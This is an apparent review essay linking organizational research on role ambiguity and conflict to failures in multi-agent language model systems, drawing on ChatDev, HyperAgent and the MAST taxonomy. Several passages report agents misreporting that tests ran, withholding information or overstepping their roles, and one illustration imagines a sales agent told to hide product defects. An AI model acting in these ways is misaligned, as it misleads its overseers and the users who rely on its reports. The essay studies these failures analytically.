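# Role ambiguity and role conflict in multi-agent language model systems

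## What roles are, in organizations and in systems of language model agents

A multi-agent system is a group of language model agents that work on a shared task or in a shared environment. Each agent is a language model that works over many steps, with instructions, a record of what has happened so far and usually some tools, such as a program for running code. Designers commonly divide the work by giving each agent a role, which is a set of duties, limits and permissions. For example, one agent plans, another writes code and another reviews it. Role ambiguity and role conflict are older terms from the study of human organizations. Roughly, role ambiguity means not knowing what a job requires, and role conflict means facing competing demands.

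Dividing work among agents often goes wrong. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which HyperAgent was fixing a bug in the plotting library matplotlib. Its Planner assigns work to a Navigator that searches the code, an Editor that changes it and an Executor that runs it. The Navigator worked out a possible fix without being asked and did not pass it on to the Planner. Later the Executor added a remark to its test output saying that the output was "just an example". The Planner thanked it for running the test and carried on as if the tests had passed.

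Many of these failures also occur in offices, where two people do the same work, nobody does a necessary task, or someone takes over a colleague's job. Organizational researchers have studied unclear and conflicting roles as one source of such problems since the 1950s. Their findings may also explain why agents fail, or the two kinds of failure may only look alike.

### How an agent gets its role

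ChatDev is a useful example because its design closely copies a company. *ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated software firm that turns a customer's short request, such as one for a Gomoku game, into a program. The work runs through design, coding and testing. Coding consists of writing the program and completing its unfinished parts, while testing consists of a review, where an agent reads the code, and a system test, where the program runs. Exactly two agents talk in each of these five subtasks. The instructor gives directions and the assistant answers with solutions until they agree, two rounds of changes leave the code unchanged, or they reach ten rounds.

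In ChatDev, a chief executive officer (CEO) and a chief technology officer (CTO) decide on the design. A programmer writes the code and then works with a reviewer and a tester. *Think-on-Process* (2024), whose method runs on top of ChatDev, lists two more roles, a designer and a chief product officer (CPO), and adds that an agent's role may change from phase to phase.

A single language model, ChatGPT-3.5, filled all these roles in the original experiments. The system prompt, the text a model receives before a conversation starts, was mainly what made one copy a programmer and another a reviewer. Qian and colleagues write this as instructor = ρ(LLM, P_I) and assistant = ρ(LLM, P_A), where LLM is the model, P_I and P_A are the two prompts, and ρ is the step of applying a prompt. Each prompt covers the aim of the subtask, the agent's role, the tools available, the rules for communicating, the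 conditions for stopping and some behavior to avoid. The programmer agent wrote programs with graphical interfaces when its prompt included a preference for them, and only command-line programs when it didn't.

A role includes more than its prompt. Tools and permissions limit what an agent can do, whatever its prompt asks. For example, a tester with no means of running code cannot run a test. An agent's place in the workflow determines whom it talks to and when. A role also includes what the agent can see. In ChatDev, two agents keep the record of their conversation within a phase, but they pass on only the finished solution at the handoff, the point where one agent's output becomes another's input. Qian and colleagues chose this so that old dialogue would not overwhelm the agents. As a result, the reviewer never sees a reason that the CEO and CTO discussed but left out of the design. The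 prompt, the permissions and any checks that enforce them together form the role specification.

*OrgAgent* (2026), like the earlier ChatDev, models its agents' roles on those of a company. It has a CEO, a CTO and a chief operating officer, along with a drafter that writes the answer and a reviewer that looks for errors in it.

### Role senders and role holders

The standard account of roles in human organizations comes from *Organizational Stress* (1964), by Robert Kahn and colleagues. Bruck's *Organizational Role Behaviour* (1970), a literature review for the Canadian government, sets it out. An office is a single point in an organization, and a role is the set of activities that go with it. Superiors, subordinates, colleagues and outside contacts depend in some way on how the person in the office does the job, so they hold expectations about it. They communicate these expectations as information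 and as pressure, and Kahn and colleagues call them role senders.

Bruck reproduces a diagram by Daniel Katz and Kahn (1966) that breaks the process into steps. A sender has expectations and communicates them as the sent role. The role holder forms an idea of what the others want, called the received role, and then acts. The sender then judges how far the holder complied and begins another round. Every step can go wrong. For example, a manager may have no settled expectation or may state it badly, and an employee may misunderstand it or may understand it and do something else.

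Agents also have role senders. The most important is the designer who writes the system prompts. The user sends part of the role with every request. In many systems, an orchestrator also sends roles during the run. An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task and assigns the parts to other agents, called its subagents or workers. Fellow agents in these systems send roles too, as when ChatDev's instructor directs its assistant.

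Unlike a manager, the designer is usually absent while the work goes on. In ChatDev, the designers' prompts come in only at the start of each subtask, and the two agents then talk in an automatic loop. A designer therefore learns how a role turned out by reading the trace, the full record of messages and actions, after the run. Employees also reshape their jobs. People with the same job description can end up doing different things, as van Vuuren (2017) points out in *Roles*, partly because they negotiate with the people around them. ChatDev's assistants can ask the instructor for missing details before they answer, but they cannot renegotiate the division of labor.

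Research on human roles relies heavily on questionnaires that measure the received role by asking people how clear or contradictory their job seems to them. Jackson and Schuler (1985), in *A Meta-analysis and Conceptual Critique of Research on Role Ambiguity*, estimated that about 85 percent of studies used one set of scales. With agents, anyone with access to the prompts can read the sent role word for word, and the trace shows the behavior, but how the model interpreted its instructions is much harder to observe. A finding about employees who feel unsure of their duties therefore does not automatically apply to agents with vaguely worded prompts.

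### Ambiguity, conflict and overload

Role ambiguity is missing or unclear information about what the holder of a role should do, how, and with what authority. The ChatDev prompts reprinted in *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (2025) contain an example. The CEO is an "active decision-maker on users' demands and other key policy issues", and the CPO is "responsible for all product-related matters". Suppose a customer asks for a chess game and the two must decide whether it needs a computer opponent. That is both a user's demand and a product matter, and neither prompt specifies who decides.

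Role conflict occurs when one role holder faces demands that no single course of action can satisfy. Kahn and colleagues distinguished four kinds. A closely related problem is overload, where the demands are compatible but too numerous.

| Kind | At work | Among agents |
|---|---|---|
| Intrasender conflict: one sender makes incompatible demands | A supervisor orders material that the normal channels cannot supply, and forbids going around them | A designer's prompt requires a tester to run the program, but the designer gave it no tool for running code |
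| Intersender conflict: several senders disagree | Management and workers want different things from a foreman | The system prompt requires clarifying questions about vague requests, and the user forbids questions |
| Interrole conflict: one holder has two roles at once | A military chaplain is both an officer and a clergyman | One agent must finish a program quickly and also, as its reviewer, hold it back until it is free of faults |
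| Person-role conflict: the role goes against the holder's own values | An executive whose personal code forbids price fixing comes under pressure to take part in it | A sales agent's prompt requires it to hide a product's defects, though its developer trained the model to be honest |
| Overload: more demands than the holder can meet | A nurse has more patients than one shift allows | A reviewer has more files to check than it can get through in ten rounds |

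The example about clarifying questions comes from *Diagnose, Localize, Align* (2025), which pairs rules in the system prompt with contrary rules from the user. Another pair combines an instruction to keep strictly to the assigned role with an instruction to drop it and act as a different one. The other agent examples are illustrations.

Person-role conflict applies least well to agents. The closest thing an agent has to personal values is the set of dispositions its model acquired in training. Those came from the company that trained the model, which is arguably another role sender, so the sales agent's conflict could equally be classed as disagreement between senders. The boundary between overload and role conflict is also unclear. *Person/Role Conflict* (1981), an article in a management journal, counts overload as a form of role conflict. For agents, overload is worth treating separately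 because it has a different remedy. More rounds or a longer memory may help an overloaded reviewer, but they won't help a tester that must run code and has no tool for running it.

The categories are not clearly separated in human data either. *Development of a Measure of Role Conflict* started from the same four kinds of conflict, cut its questionnaire from 96 items to 43 after a pilot study, and found three interpretable dimensions in the remaining items. Role ambiguity and role conflict tend to occur together but are distinct. Jackson and Schuler estimate a correlation of 0.42 between them, after correcting for measurement error and similar distortions, and find that both have mostly weak links to job performance.

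Engineers sometimes use the term "role conflict" differently. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says it arises when agents have overlapping responsibilities, and recommends specifying which role takes precedence for each type of task or appointing a separate agent as arbiter. In the older vocabulary, this is closer to ambiguity about authority, like the problem between ChatDev's CEO and CPO. It becomes role conflict in Kahn's sense only when one of the agents receives incompatible demands as a result.

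### An unclear role and a disobeyed one

An agent may stray from its job because its role was unclear or because it did not follow a clear one. Cemri and colleagues name four possible causes of departures from specifications: flaws in the design of roles and workflow, poorly written user prompts, a model that cannot understand its instructions, and a model that understands them but does not follow them. The first two are faults in the sent role, the third is a fault in the received role, and the fourth is a fault in behavior. Rewriting a role should help with faults in its text and may help with misunderstanding, but there is less reason to expect it to help when an agent understands its instructions and does not follow them.

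Failure data can obscure this distinction. Cemri and colleagues identify a kind of failure called "disobey role specification", in which an agent does not keep to the defined responsibilities and limits of its role and may behave like another agent. That wording presupposes a defined role, yet they place it under "specification issues", the category for failures that originate in system design and in poor or ambiguous prompts. A count of these failures alone therefore cannot show how many of the roles were unclear.

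One way to find out is to clarify the text and run the system again. Cemri and colleagues did this with a task description rather than a role description. They asked ChatDev for a standard version of Wordle, a word-guessing game with a new word each day, and got a program with a small fixed list of words. When they explicitly ruled out a fixed word bank, ChatDev still used a fixed list and made some new errors. Vagueness in the request was evidently not the main cause. Cemri and colleagues attributed the failure to the design of the system, but the result is equally consistent with the model failing to follow a plain instruction.

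Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Role Consistency in Multi-Agent Collaboration via Quantitative Role Clarity*, treat an agent as a language model *L*, a written role description *R* and a record of behavior *B*. Ambiguity is then a defect of *R*, and disobedience is a mismatch between *R* and *B*. Their "role clarity" score, however, compares the meaning of each agent's behavior with that of every role description, and it is high when each agent's behavior resembles its own description and no other. A vague description can score well if the behavior happens to match it. A low score can come from an agent that strays from its role, or from two descriptions so alike that no behavior could match only one of them. Zhou and colleagues also observe that limits set by a prompt weaken over many rounds of interaction, which results in role drift, an agent's gradual departure from a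 role it kept to at first.

The label "Role Issue" in *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also needs careful reading. Its definition covers both unclear role assignment and agents that do not keep to their roles, but in most of the cases the software failed to produce a valid role assignment. In a few others, a log recorded the wrong role label for a message, which a better role description would not have prevented.

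### Duplicated work, gaps and overstepping

An unclear role is only one possible cause of duplicated work, responsibility gaps and role overstepping. For example, two agents may search the same files because the orchestrator gave them overlapping instructions, or because one of them lost part of its record and started on work that was never assigned to it.

A responsibility gap is necessary work or checking that no agent treats as its own. Cemri and colleagues found a chess program from ChatDev that had passed every round of verification and still accepted invalid moves. The verifying agent had checked things like whether the code compiled, but not whether the program followed the rules of chess. If its role included checking the rules, it did its job badly, but if its role covered only the code, there was a responsibility gap. A formal scheme for assigning responsibility can still leave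 such gaps. *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) defines an organization of agents by its roles, the model behind each role, a way of coordinating, and a label that makes each role responsible, accountable, consulted or informed. The definition allows at most one accountable role but does not require one.

Role overstepping means that an agent does or decides something that belongs to another agent's role. The term presupposes a boundary between roles, so it is hard to apply where that boundary is unclear. If ChatDev's CEO decides on the computer opponent, whether it has overstepped depends on how one reads two prompts that don't settle whose decision it is.

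The HyperAgent run probably involved both unclear roles and departures from clear ones. The Navigator went beyond its role when it worked out a fix, and then did not pass on something the Planner could have used. Running tests was the Executor's central duty, so its example output looks more like a failure to do a clear job than the result of an unclear one. It is less clear which agent had to check that a test had actually run. The Planner took the Executor's message as proof, and if no agent's role included that check, each could have kept to its role and the false result would still have been accepted.

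## How much unclear and conflicting roles cost human workers

Many workers are unsure what their job requires. In a Gallup survey from November 2024, reported by Fortune (2025), just under half of US employees "strongly agreed" that they know what their employer expects of them. Many of the others may have agreed less strongly, so the share who are confused may be smaller than half. Unclear and conflicting roles are fairly strongly linked to dissatisfaction and tension, and more weakly to job performance.

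### Measuring ambiguity and conflict

Most of the studies use a questionnaire that Rizzo, House and Lirtzman published in 1970. It has 14 items, six about ambiguity and eight about conflict, according to QIC-WD's *Role Stress*, a 2022 summary of the research. One ambiguity item asks whether respondents know their responsibilities. One conflict item asks whether two or more people want incompatible things from them, and another asks whether they have to break a rule to complete an assignment.

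The answers are fairly consistent. Jackson and Schuler put the reliability of both scales at 0.89, where 1 would mean no random error. However, critics have objected to the wording because some items describe the respondent while others describe other people, and some describe something good while others describe something bad. Someone who tends to blame other people could therefore report plenty of conflict and little ambiguity in almost any job. Jackson and Schuler considered the scales satisfactory based on two earlier evaluations. Schuler had co-written both, and House, one of the questionnaire's creators, had co-written one.

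A single ambiguity score also doesn't show which part of a job is unclear. Breaugh and Colihan, in *Measuring facets of job ambiguity*, developed separate scales for work methods, scheduling and performance criteria. A nurse, for example, may know how to give an injection but not which patient to treat first or what the ward manager counts as good work.

### Correlations with performance

A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies. The results here are correlations, which run from −1 to 1, and a negative value means that people who report more ambiguity or conflict tend to perform worse. Random error in a questionnaire or a performance rating makes a real association look weaker, so researchers usually correct for it. The basic correction is:

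corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the role scale × reliability of the performance measure)

Jackson and Schuler found about 200 relevant articles and could use 96 of them. They also corrected for samples that covered only a narrow range of ambiguity or conflict. Their corrected correlations with performance depend heavily on how the studies measured it:

| Measure of performance | Role ambiguity | Role conflict |
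|---|---|---|
| Workers' ratings of themselves | −0.37 (11 samples, 1,312 people) | −0.03 (7 samples, 1,037 people) |
| Other people's ratings | −0.12 (17 samples, 3,320 people) | −0.11 (14 samples, 3,119 people) |
| Objective measures, such as sales | −0.10 (9 samples, 1,330 people) | 0.02 (3 samples, 769 people) |

Tubre and Collins (2000), in *Jackson and Schuler (1985) revisited*, repeated the analysis with a larger database. They estimated a correlation of −0.21 between role ambiguity and performance, and one of −0.07 between role conflict and performance, which they called negligible.

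Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that two measures have in common, which here is about 4 percent for ambiguity and performance and about half of one percent for conflict and performance. Nearly all the differences in performance between workers are therefore associated with other factors, such as skill, experience or luck. A correlation of −0.21 for ambiguity is still noticeable across a large workforce. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 57 of every 100 workers with below-median ambiguity would perform above the median, compared with 43 of every 100 with above-median ambiguity. For conflict, the numbers are 52 and 48.

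Part of the gap between −0.12 and −0.21 may come from the correction. Jackson and Schuler assumed a reliability of 0.94 for other people's ratings. Tubre and Collins used the agreement between different raters, which is usually lower because two supervisors often judge the same person differently. The observed correlation in Jackson and Schuler's data was −0.08. With their reliabilities, the formula above gives −0.09, and their adjustment for narrow samples accounts for most of the rest of their correction. If the reliability of the ratings were 0.5, the formula alone would give −0.12.

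Other meta-analyses agree on the direction of the association but not on its size. *Work Role Ambiguity, Job Satisfaction, and Job Performance* (Abramis, 1994) pooled 39 studies and found only a very weak link between ambiguity and performance. *A meta-analysis of work demand stressors and job performance* (Gilboa, Shirom and colleagues, 2008) combined 169 samples with 35,265 employees and compared seven sources of stress. Role ambiguity and situational constraints had the strongest negative links with performance, ahead of role conflict, overload and job insecurity. The correlations for ambiguity and conflict were smaller in studies that used the 1970 questionnaire than in studies that used other scales, so the questionnaire's flaws may lead studies to underestimate the association rather than overestimate it.

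The newest meta-analysis, by Sawhney and colleagues (2026), covers 515 studies from 1964 to 2024. HCAMag's *Workload isn’t the problem. This is the top workplace stressor* puts the number of workers at nearly 800,000, while People Matters' *Journal of vocational behaviour report* puts it at nearly 80,000. According to HCAMag, ambiguity is responsible for 80.7 percent of the decline in task performance. That figure is probably ambiguity's share of what ambiguity, conflict and overload explain together, not the size of the decline, so the effect itself could be small. If the three together explained 6 percent of the variance in performance, for example, ambiguity would account for a little under 5 percent. According to People Matters, conflict ranked first for burnout, psychological distress and the intention to quit.

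### Reasons to doubt the correlations

Most of the studies surveyed people only once, and many asked the same person about both ambiguity and performance. Someone who dislikes the job may answer both questions negatively, which would inflate the correlation. In the table, the correlation between ambiguity and performance is −0.37 when workers rate themselves and −0.12 when somebody else rates them, which suggests that this bias is a serious concern for the largest estimate and less so for the smaller ones.

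Surveying the same people repeatedly can help establish which comes first, the role problems or their apparent effects. Jackson and Schuler found three studies that did this for job satisfaction, and all three supported the view that unclear and conflicting roles precede dissatisfaction. Such studies are still unusual, and *Time versus nature* (2025), which surveyed 101 full-time workers ten times within a year, noted that few studies had directly examined the role of time.

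Poor performance may also cause reports of ambiguity. Jackson and Schuler describe a 1975 experiment by Staw that manipulated the feedback people received about their performance. Those who thought they had done badly were more likely to describe the situation as ambiguous than those who thought they had done well. Ratings by supervisors don't fully remove this problem, because a supervisor who rates an employee badly may also have told the employee so. Jackson and Schuler found this explanation provocative but incomplete, because it is unclear why people would blame poor results on ambiguity and not on conflict, which has almost no correlation with self-rated performance.

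Laboratory studies avoid some of these problems, because an outsider can judge how ambiguous a situation is. Shalit (1977) analyzed 75 randomly selected laboratory studies and found that people performed better in less ambiguous situations. However, most of that ambiguity concerned tasks, not roles. For example, an accountant looking for the cause of a discrepancy may have a clear role and still not know how to proceed.

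Smith (1957) came closer to testing role ambiguity, using groups that played Twenty Questions. Some groups included a planted member who stayed silent, and half of those groups heard in advance that this person was always quiet. Groups with a silent member were less satisfied and performed worse, whether or not they had heard this. Jackson and Schuler read the result as evidence that ambiguity does harm, but the advance notice should have removed at least some of the ambiguity. The groups may have suffered simply because one member contributed nothing.

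The correlations behind these averages also vary between settings. Jackson and Schuler suggested that ambiguity might do more damage in jobs that depend on dealing with other people than in jobs that depend mainly on the task itself, but they could not test this with their data. Tubre and Collins later found that the link between ambiguity and performance varies with the type of job and with who rates performance, while the link for conflict stays small. In Jackson and Schuler's data on performance ratings by others, the estimated true correlations for ambiguity have a standard deviation of 0.10 around their average of −0.12. If they follow a bell curve, more ambiguity would go with slightly better performance in about one setting in nine.

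### Attempts to clarify roles

The most direct evidence that clarifying roles works comes from the business service division of a large university. In *A Field Experiment Testing Supervisory Role Clarification*, Schaubroeck, Ganster and colleagues (1993) first had top managers clarify what each department was responsible for. They then trained supervisors to discuss roles with their subordinates, and randomly assigned workers either to have such a discussion or to wait for one. The discussions appeared to reduce role ambiguity and dissatisfaction with supervisors, but had no effect on other kinds of strain, physical symptoms or time lost to illness. None of these outcomes measures job performance, so they don't show whether people work better once their roles are clearer.

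Role conflict fell in both groups, so the discussions cannot explain the decline. The managers' earlier work on departmental roles may have contributed, since it affected everyone, but the experiment had no group without it.

Jackson (1983) ran a field experiment that gave hospital nursing staff more participation in decisions. Greater participation was weakly associated with less role ambiguity and conflict after three months, and moderately associated after six. One possible reason is that employees who take part in decisions learn more about what others expect of them and can influence those expectations.

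Written rules may reduce role ambiguity more than role conflict. Jackson and Schuler estimate that formalization, the extent to which written rules and procedures govern the work, has a correlation of −0.49 with ambiguity but only −0.11 with conflict. For professionals, formal rules can even increase role conflict when they contradict their profession's norms. For example, a new hospital procedure might make it clear what a doctor must do but require something the doctor considers bad medicine.

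### Knowing one's own role and everyone else's

All of this evidence is about individuals, but a multi-agent system is a group. There is much less research on groups. *A Longitudinal Evaluation of the Impact of Organizational Structure on Role Ambiguity*, a dissertation on work-group performance, notes that role ambiguity within autonomous work groups has largely gone unreviewed.

Barke and Prechelt (2019), in *Role clarity deficiencies can wreck agile teams*, studied five German software teams that used Scrum, a method in which the team, not a manager, divides up the work. They conducted 16 interviews and observed 33 meetings, following one team for 11 months. They distinguish local role clarity, in which a team member understands and accepts their own role, from team-wide role clarity, in which members also understand and accept one another's roles and know how to support one another in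 them.

One tester expected somebody else to work out his role, and his colleagues did not know what it was. When Barke and Prechelt asked team members to briefly describe each of their colleagues, several left him out. He had the technical skills for the job, but he never asked the questions that would have made his work useful to the others.

A developer on the same team sometimes finished work before the team had discussed it, without telling anyone. This was somewhat like the unrequested fix by HyperAgent's Navigator. A colleague complained that it forced decisions on the team and created extra work later. The product owner, who defines what the software must do, eventually mediated. After that, the developer presented his ideas before writing the code.

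A third case shows that a person can be sure of a role that colleagues see differently. A developer considered himself a top performer, while his team thought his work was weak. Feedback surprised him every time. The company eventually let him go but kept a slower, less skilled developer who knew his own limits. In all, Barke and Prechelt saw five people leave their companies, and role problems played a major part in four of those departures.

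These cases are detailed, but Barke and Prechelt acknowledge that their method is unsuitable for measuring how often such problems occur. The cases also can't show how much harm the problems do, and all the teams were German and used Scrum. There was no comparison group, so some of the conflicts may have started with personality or poor work and only later have looked like disputes about roles. The distinction between the two kinds of clarity is still useful, because the 1970 questionnaire mostly misses it. An employee can truthfully answer that they know their responsibilities even if nobody else on the team knows them.

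### Missing information, strain and motivation

One way unclear roles could lower performance is by depriving people of information. A worker who doesn't know what others want may work hard on the wrong thing. Role conflict has a similar effect, since no amount of effort will satisfy incompatible demands. Jackson and Schuler call this the cognitive explanation.

Unclear and conflicting roles also lower performance by affecting workers' feelings and motivation. People who cannot tell what counts as success have less reason to expect that effort will lead to good results, or that good results will be rewarded, so they try less hard. Unclear and conflicting demands also cause anxiety and exhaustion, which leave less energy for the work.

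*A Meta-Analytic Test of the Challenge Stressor–Hindrance Stressor Framework* (LePine, Podsakoff and LePine, 2005) pooled role ambiguity and role conflict with other "hindrance stressors", such as organizational politics and inadequate resources. The corrected correlation between these hindrances and performance was −0.20, based on 73 correlations and 14,943 people. The correlation with strain was much stronger, at 0.58.

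They then estimated the effect of hindrances while holding constant "challenge stressors" such as workload and time pressure. One standard deviation more of hindrances went with performance 0.27 standard deviations lower. Multiplying their coefficients along each path divides this figure into three parts:

- about 0.09 runs through strain (0.50 × 0.18);
- about 0.07 runs through lower motivation (0.19 × 0.39);
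- about 0.11 remains when strain and motivation are taken out.

The remainder is only weak evidence that missing information also does harm directly. LePine and colleagues pooled all the hindrances, including inadequate resources, which can hold up work even when everyone is well informed, so an estimate for ambiguity alone could be quite different. The underlying data are also mostly correlations, so the division is valid only if the causes run in the order set out in the model.

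Only the information route applies to a language model without assuming anything about what it feels. Suppose a prompt tells an agent to test a program but omits which of two versions to test. Neither effort nor calm would supply the missing fact. The agent might ask, if its role allows questions, or it might guess and test the old version.

The other route depends on fatigue, anxiety and hopes of reward. Agents do not carry fatigue over from earlier work, because a new run normally starts from the same trained model. Models learn from human writing, so they may produce discouraged-sounding text after repeated failures, and this text could conceivably affect their later steps. Correlations between employees' anxiety and their performance cannot establish such an effect, which would need evidence from agents.

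### What the findings predict for agents

Research on human workers suggests that vague roles should make a multi-agent system perform somewhat worse, though the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The effect could be smaller than in people, whose performance suffers partly through strain and lower motivation. It could also be larger. Employees fill gaps in their instructions by watching colleagues and learning on the job, and Jackson and Schuler found that people with longer tenure report slightly less ambiguity (a correlation of −0.16). An agent that starts each run with only its prompt has less chance to do this. A designer can also write a role far vaguer than any employer would, outside the range that the human studies cover.

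Clarifying an agent's role should help if the new text gives the agent information it needed and lacked. A statement of which files a reviewer must check might do this, but a longer description of its personality would not. The findings on agile teams suggest that agents may also need to know one another's roles, particularly when their work is interdependent. The prediction that clarification helps has a plausible mechanism but little direct support from human experiments, since Schaubroeck and colleagues showed that clarification reduces ambiguity but not that it improves performance.

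The third prediction, that conflict should harm performance less than ambiguity does, is the least secure. Tubre and Collins found a clear difference, but in Jackson and Schuler's data on ratings by others the correlations are almost equal. The human studies may also underestimate the harm from conflict. When two managers make incompatible demands, an employee can satisfy the one who writes the performance review and receive a good rating, even though the other manager's demand goes unmet. Employees can also ask the managers to settle the matter between themselves, which many agents have no means of doing. A fair test with agents would therefore score each sender's demands separately, so that satisfying one sender could not hide a failure to satisfy another.

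## How often failure taxonomies find role problems

Researchers who read the traces of failed runs have so far recorded few role problems, though such problems should appear there if unclear roles harm agents as they seem to harm employees. In the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), by Cemri and colleagues, agents that depart from their roles account for 1.5 percent of recorded failures. One later study puts role problems at about 4 percent, and another puts role and access problems together at about 12 percent. But each study counts something different, and none counts failures that began with an unclear role.

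### How MAST came about

Cemri and colleagues started without a list of expected failures. Six experts read 150 traces from five systems and named whatever went wrong. The systems were ChatDev, HyperAgent, MetaGPT, AppWorld and AG2. MetaGPT imitates a software company, as ChatDev does. In AppWorld, a supervisor directs agents that each operate one service, such as Gmail or Spotify. AG2 is a toolkit for building agents. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines, and each expert spent over 20 hours on them. The experts stopped when further reading turned up no new kinds of failure.

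Three annotators then tested whether they could apply the categories consistently. In each of three rounds, they independently labeled five traces, discussed their disagreements, and added, merged, removed or redefined categories. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 0 means that the annotators agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means that they always agree. Kappa was 0.24 at first and averaged 0.88 in the final rounds. It was 0.79 in a further round on two systems that were not used to develop the taxonomy.

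The definitions had evidently become much easier to apply. But annotators can agree that an agent repeated a step without knowing why it repeated it. The three rounds also covered only 15 traces in total, so they can hardly have tested rare labels, including the one for roles.

The finished taxonomy has 14 failure modes in three categories. The latest revision, from October 2025, applies it to 1,642 runs of seven systems:

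| Category | Failure mode | Share of recorded failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% |
| | Disobeying the role specification | 1.5% |
| | Repeating completed steps | 15.7% |
| | Losing the conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Not recognizing when to stop | 12.4% |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Not asking for clarification | 6.8% |
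| | Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Withholding information | 0.85% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Acting against its own reasoning | 13.2% |
| Verification | Ending too early | 6.2% |
| | Checking incompletely or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Checking incorrectly | 9.1% |

The role label applies to agents that stray from their assigned roles, as HyperAgent's Navigator arguably did when it worked out a fix that no one had requested. It is the second-rarest label in the table, after the one for withheld information.

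In the April 2025 version of the study, which used fewer traces, the role label accounted for 0.5 percent of failures, repeated steps for 17.14 percent, and not asking for clarification for 11.65 percent. The differences between the two versions don't indicate a trend, since the later version added runs, tasks and models.

The percentages in the table add up to 100, so they are shares of all labels, not of all runs, and one run can have many labels. For example, ChatDev received the role label in 45 of its 100 runs with CodeLlama-7b, a small open model from 2023, but the role label made up only 5.6 percent of the 801 labels in those runs.

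### Automated labels and weak models

Human experts labeled only a small part of the 1,642 traces, while OpenAI's o1 model labeled all of them, using the definitions and some worked examples. On traces that experts had also labeled, o1 found 77 percent of the experts' labels, and 83 percent of o1's labels matched theirs. It agreed with the experts on 94 percent of the yes-or-no decisions about whether a label applied. It follows that o1 added a label in about 3 of every 100 decisions where the experts had not.

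This error rate matters a lot for a rare label. If o1's errors fell evenly on all 14 failure modes, it would wrongly report about three role violations in every 100 runs. ChatDev received the role label in 4 of 100 runs with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a stronger open model than CodeLlama, so most of those labels could be errors. Errors at this rate could not account for most of the 45 labels it received with CodeLlama.

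The role labels also come mostly from a small part of the data. Cemri and colleagues ran ChatDev and MetaGPT 100 times each with each of the two open models, and these 400 runs produced 62 role labels. If the average run in the full dataset has about three labels of any kind, the dataset contains about 74 role labels. That would leave about a dozen for the other 1,242 runs, which used models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

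ChatDev's role prompts were presumably the same for both open models, so unclear prompts alone cannot explain the difference between 4 and 45. CodeLlama probably often failed to understand or follow its role. The newest model in the dataset, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was released in February 2025 and is nearly two years old. Current models probably follow clear role instructions more reliably, but that does not help when an agent's prompt does not specify who makes a decision.

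### Experiments with clearer roles

Counting labels cannot show what would have happened with clearer roles. Cemri and colleagues therefore changed ChatDev in two ways and tested it on 32 programming tasks, ranging from a two-player chess game to a body mass index calculator.

In some ChatDev traces, the CPO ended a discussion with the CEO before they had fully dealt with the constraints of the task. In one change, Cemri and colleagues rewrote the role prompts so that only the superior agent could finalize a conversation. They also told the verifying agents to concentrate on edge cases specific to the task. ChatDev's success rate rose from 25.0 to 34.4 percent.

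The other change was to the workflow. ChatDev normally goes through its phases only once, but the new version could return to earlier ones. It stopped only when the CTO confirmed that the work satisfied all the reviews, or when it reached a maximum number of iterations. Cemri and colleagues describe this elsewhere as an added check of the task's high-level goals. The success rate was 40.6 percent, 15.6 points above the original.

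The CPO's early exits show how hard the role label is to interpret. Cemri and colleagues class them as disobeying the role specification. But in ChatDev, either agent can send the signal that ends a conversation, so the CPO used a power that the design gave it. On this reading, the exits are a case of role ambiguity because the prompts lacked a rule about authority, and the researchers fixed this by adding one. However, the two agents are supposed to talk until they agree, so if the CPO stopped before the CEO had agreed, it broke a fairly clear rule.

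The size of the gains is uncertain. With 32 tasks, 9.4 points means three more working programs (11 instead of 8), and 15.6 points means five more. If a change had no effect, each task whose result differed would be equally likely to have improved or got worse, so three differences would all go the same way one time in four, and five would do so one time in 16. If some tasks got worse while others improved, the evidence is weaker. On HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, the success rate was 89.6 percent originally, 90.3 percent with the new prompts and 91.5 percent with the new workflow.

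The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of role clarity. The new prompts combined a rule about authority with better instructions for checking, so either could have produced the gain. The new workflow made the CTO responsible for approving the result, but it also gave the agents more chances to correct their work.

A second experiment used math problems. In the original AG2 setup, a student agent worked with an assistant that could run Python code. One new version gave them a better-organized prompt with a section on verification. Another divided the work among a problem solver, a coder and a verifier, and only the verifier could end the conversation. Cemri and colleagues tested each version six times on 200 problems from GSM-Plus, a collection of deliberately altered school math problems:

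| Version | Correct answers with GPT-4 | Correct answers with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.75% | 84.25% |
| Better-organized prompt | 89.75% | 89.00% |
| Three specialized roles | 85.50% | 88.83% |

The specialized roles helped with GPT-4o but made no statistically significant difference with GPT-4. The better prompt helped with both models without changing the division of labor. It also told the agents to answer "None" if a problem lacked necessary data, which may have helped with some of the altered problems. On this task, specialized roles were at best about as useful as a better description of the work.

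Cemri and colleagues also compared the failure labels before and after each change. Reorganizing the agents reduced the number of labels more than rewriting the prompts did in both ChatDev and AG2. In AG2, however, the reorganized agents did not solve more problems than the agents with the rewritten prompt, so fewer labels don't necessarily mean better results.

### Organization or model ability

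Cemri and colleagues argue that many failures come from how the agents are organized, not from the limits of each agent. They conjecture that better models alone will not fix these failures, and note that human organizations of capable people can also fail badly if their structure is flawed.

Their main evidence is that success rates improved while the underlying model stayed the same. A comparison of ChatDev and MetaGPT, both using GPT-4o, also supports their claim. MetaGPT had 60 to 68 percent fewer failures than ChatDev in system design and in coordination between agents, but 1.56 times as many in verification. ChatDev's separate review and testing phases may be why its verification failed less often.

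The number of failures clearly depends on the system's design, but it also depends on the model. ChatDev accumulated 801 failure labels in 100 runs with CodeLlama and 293 in 100 runs with Qwen. MetaGPT had 39 percent fewer "system design" failures with GPT-4o than with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, even though the design was the same, so that category cannot consist only of design faults.

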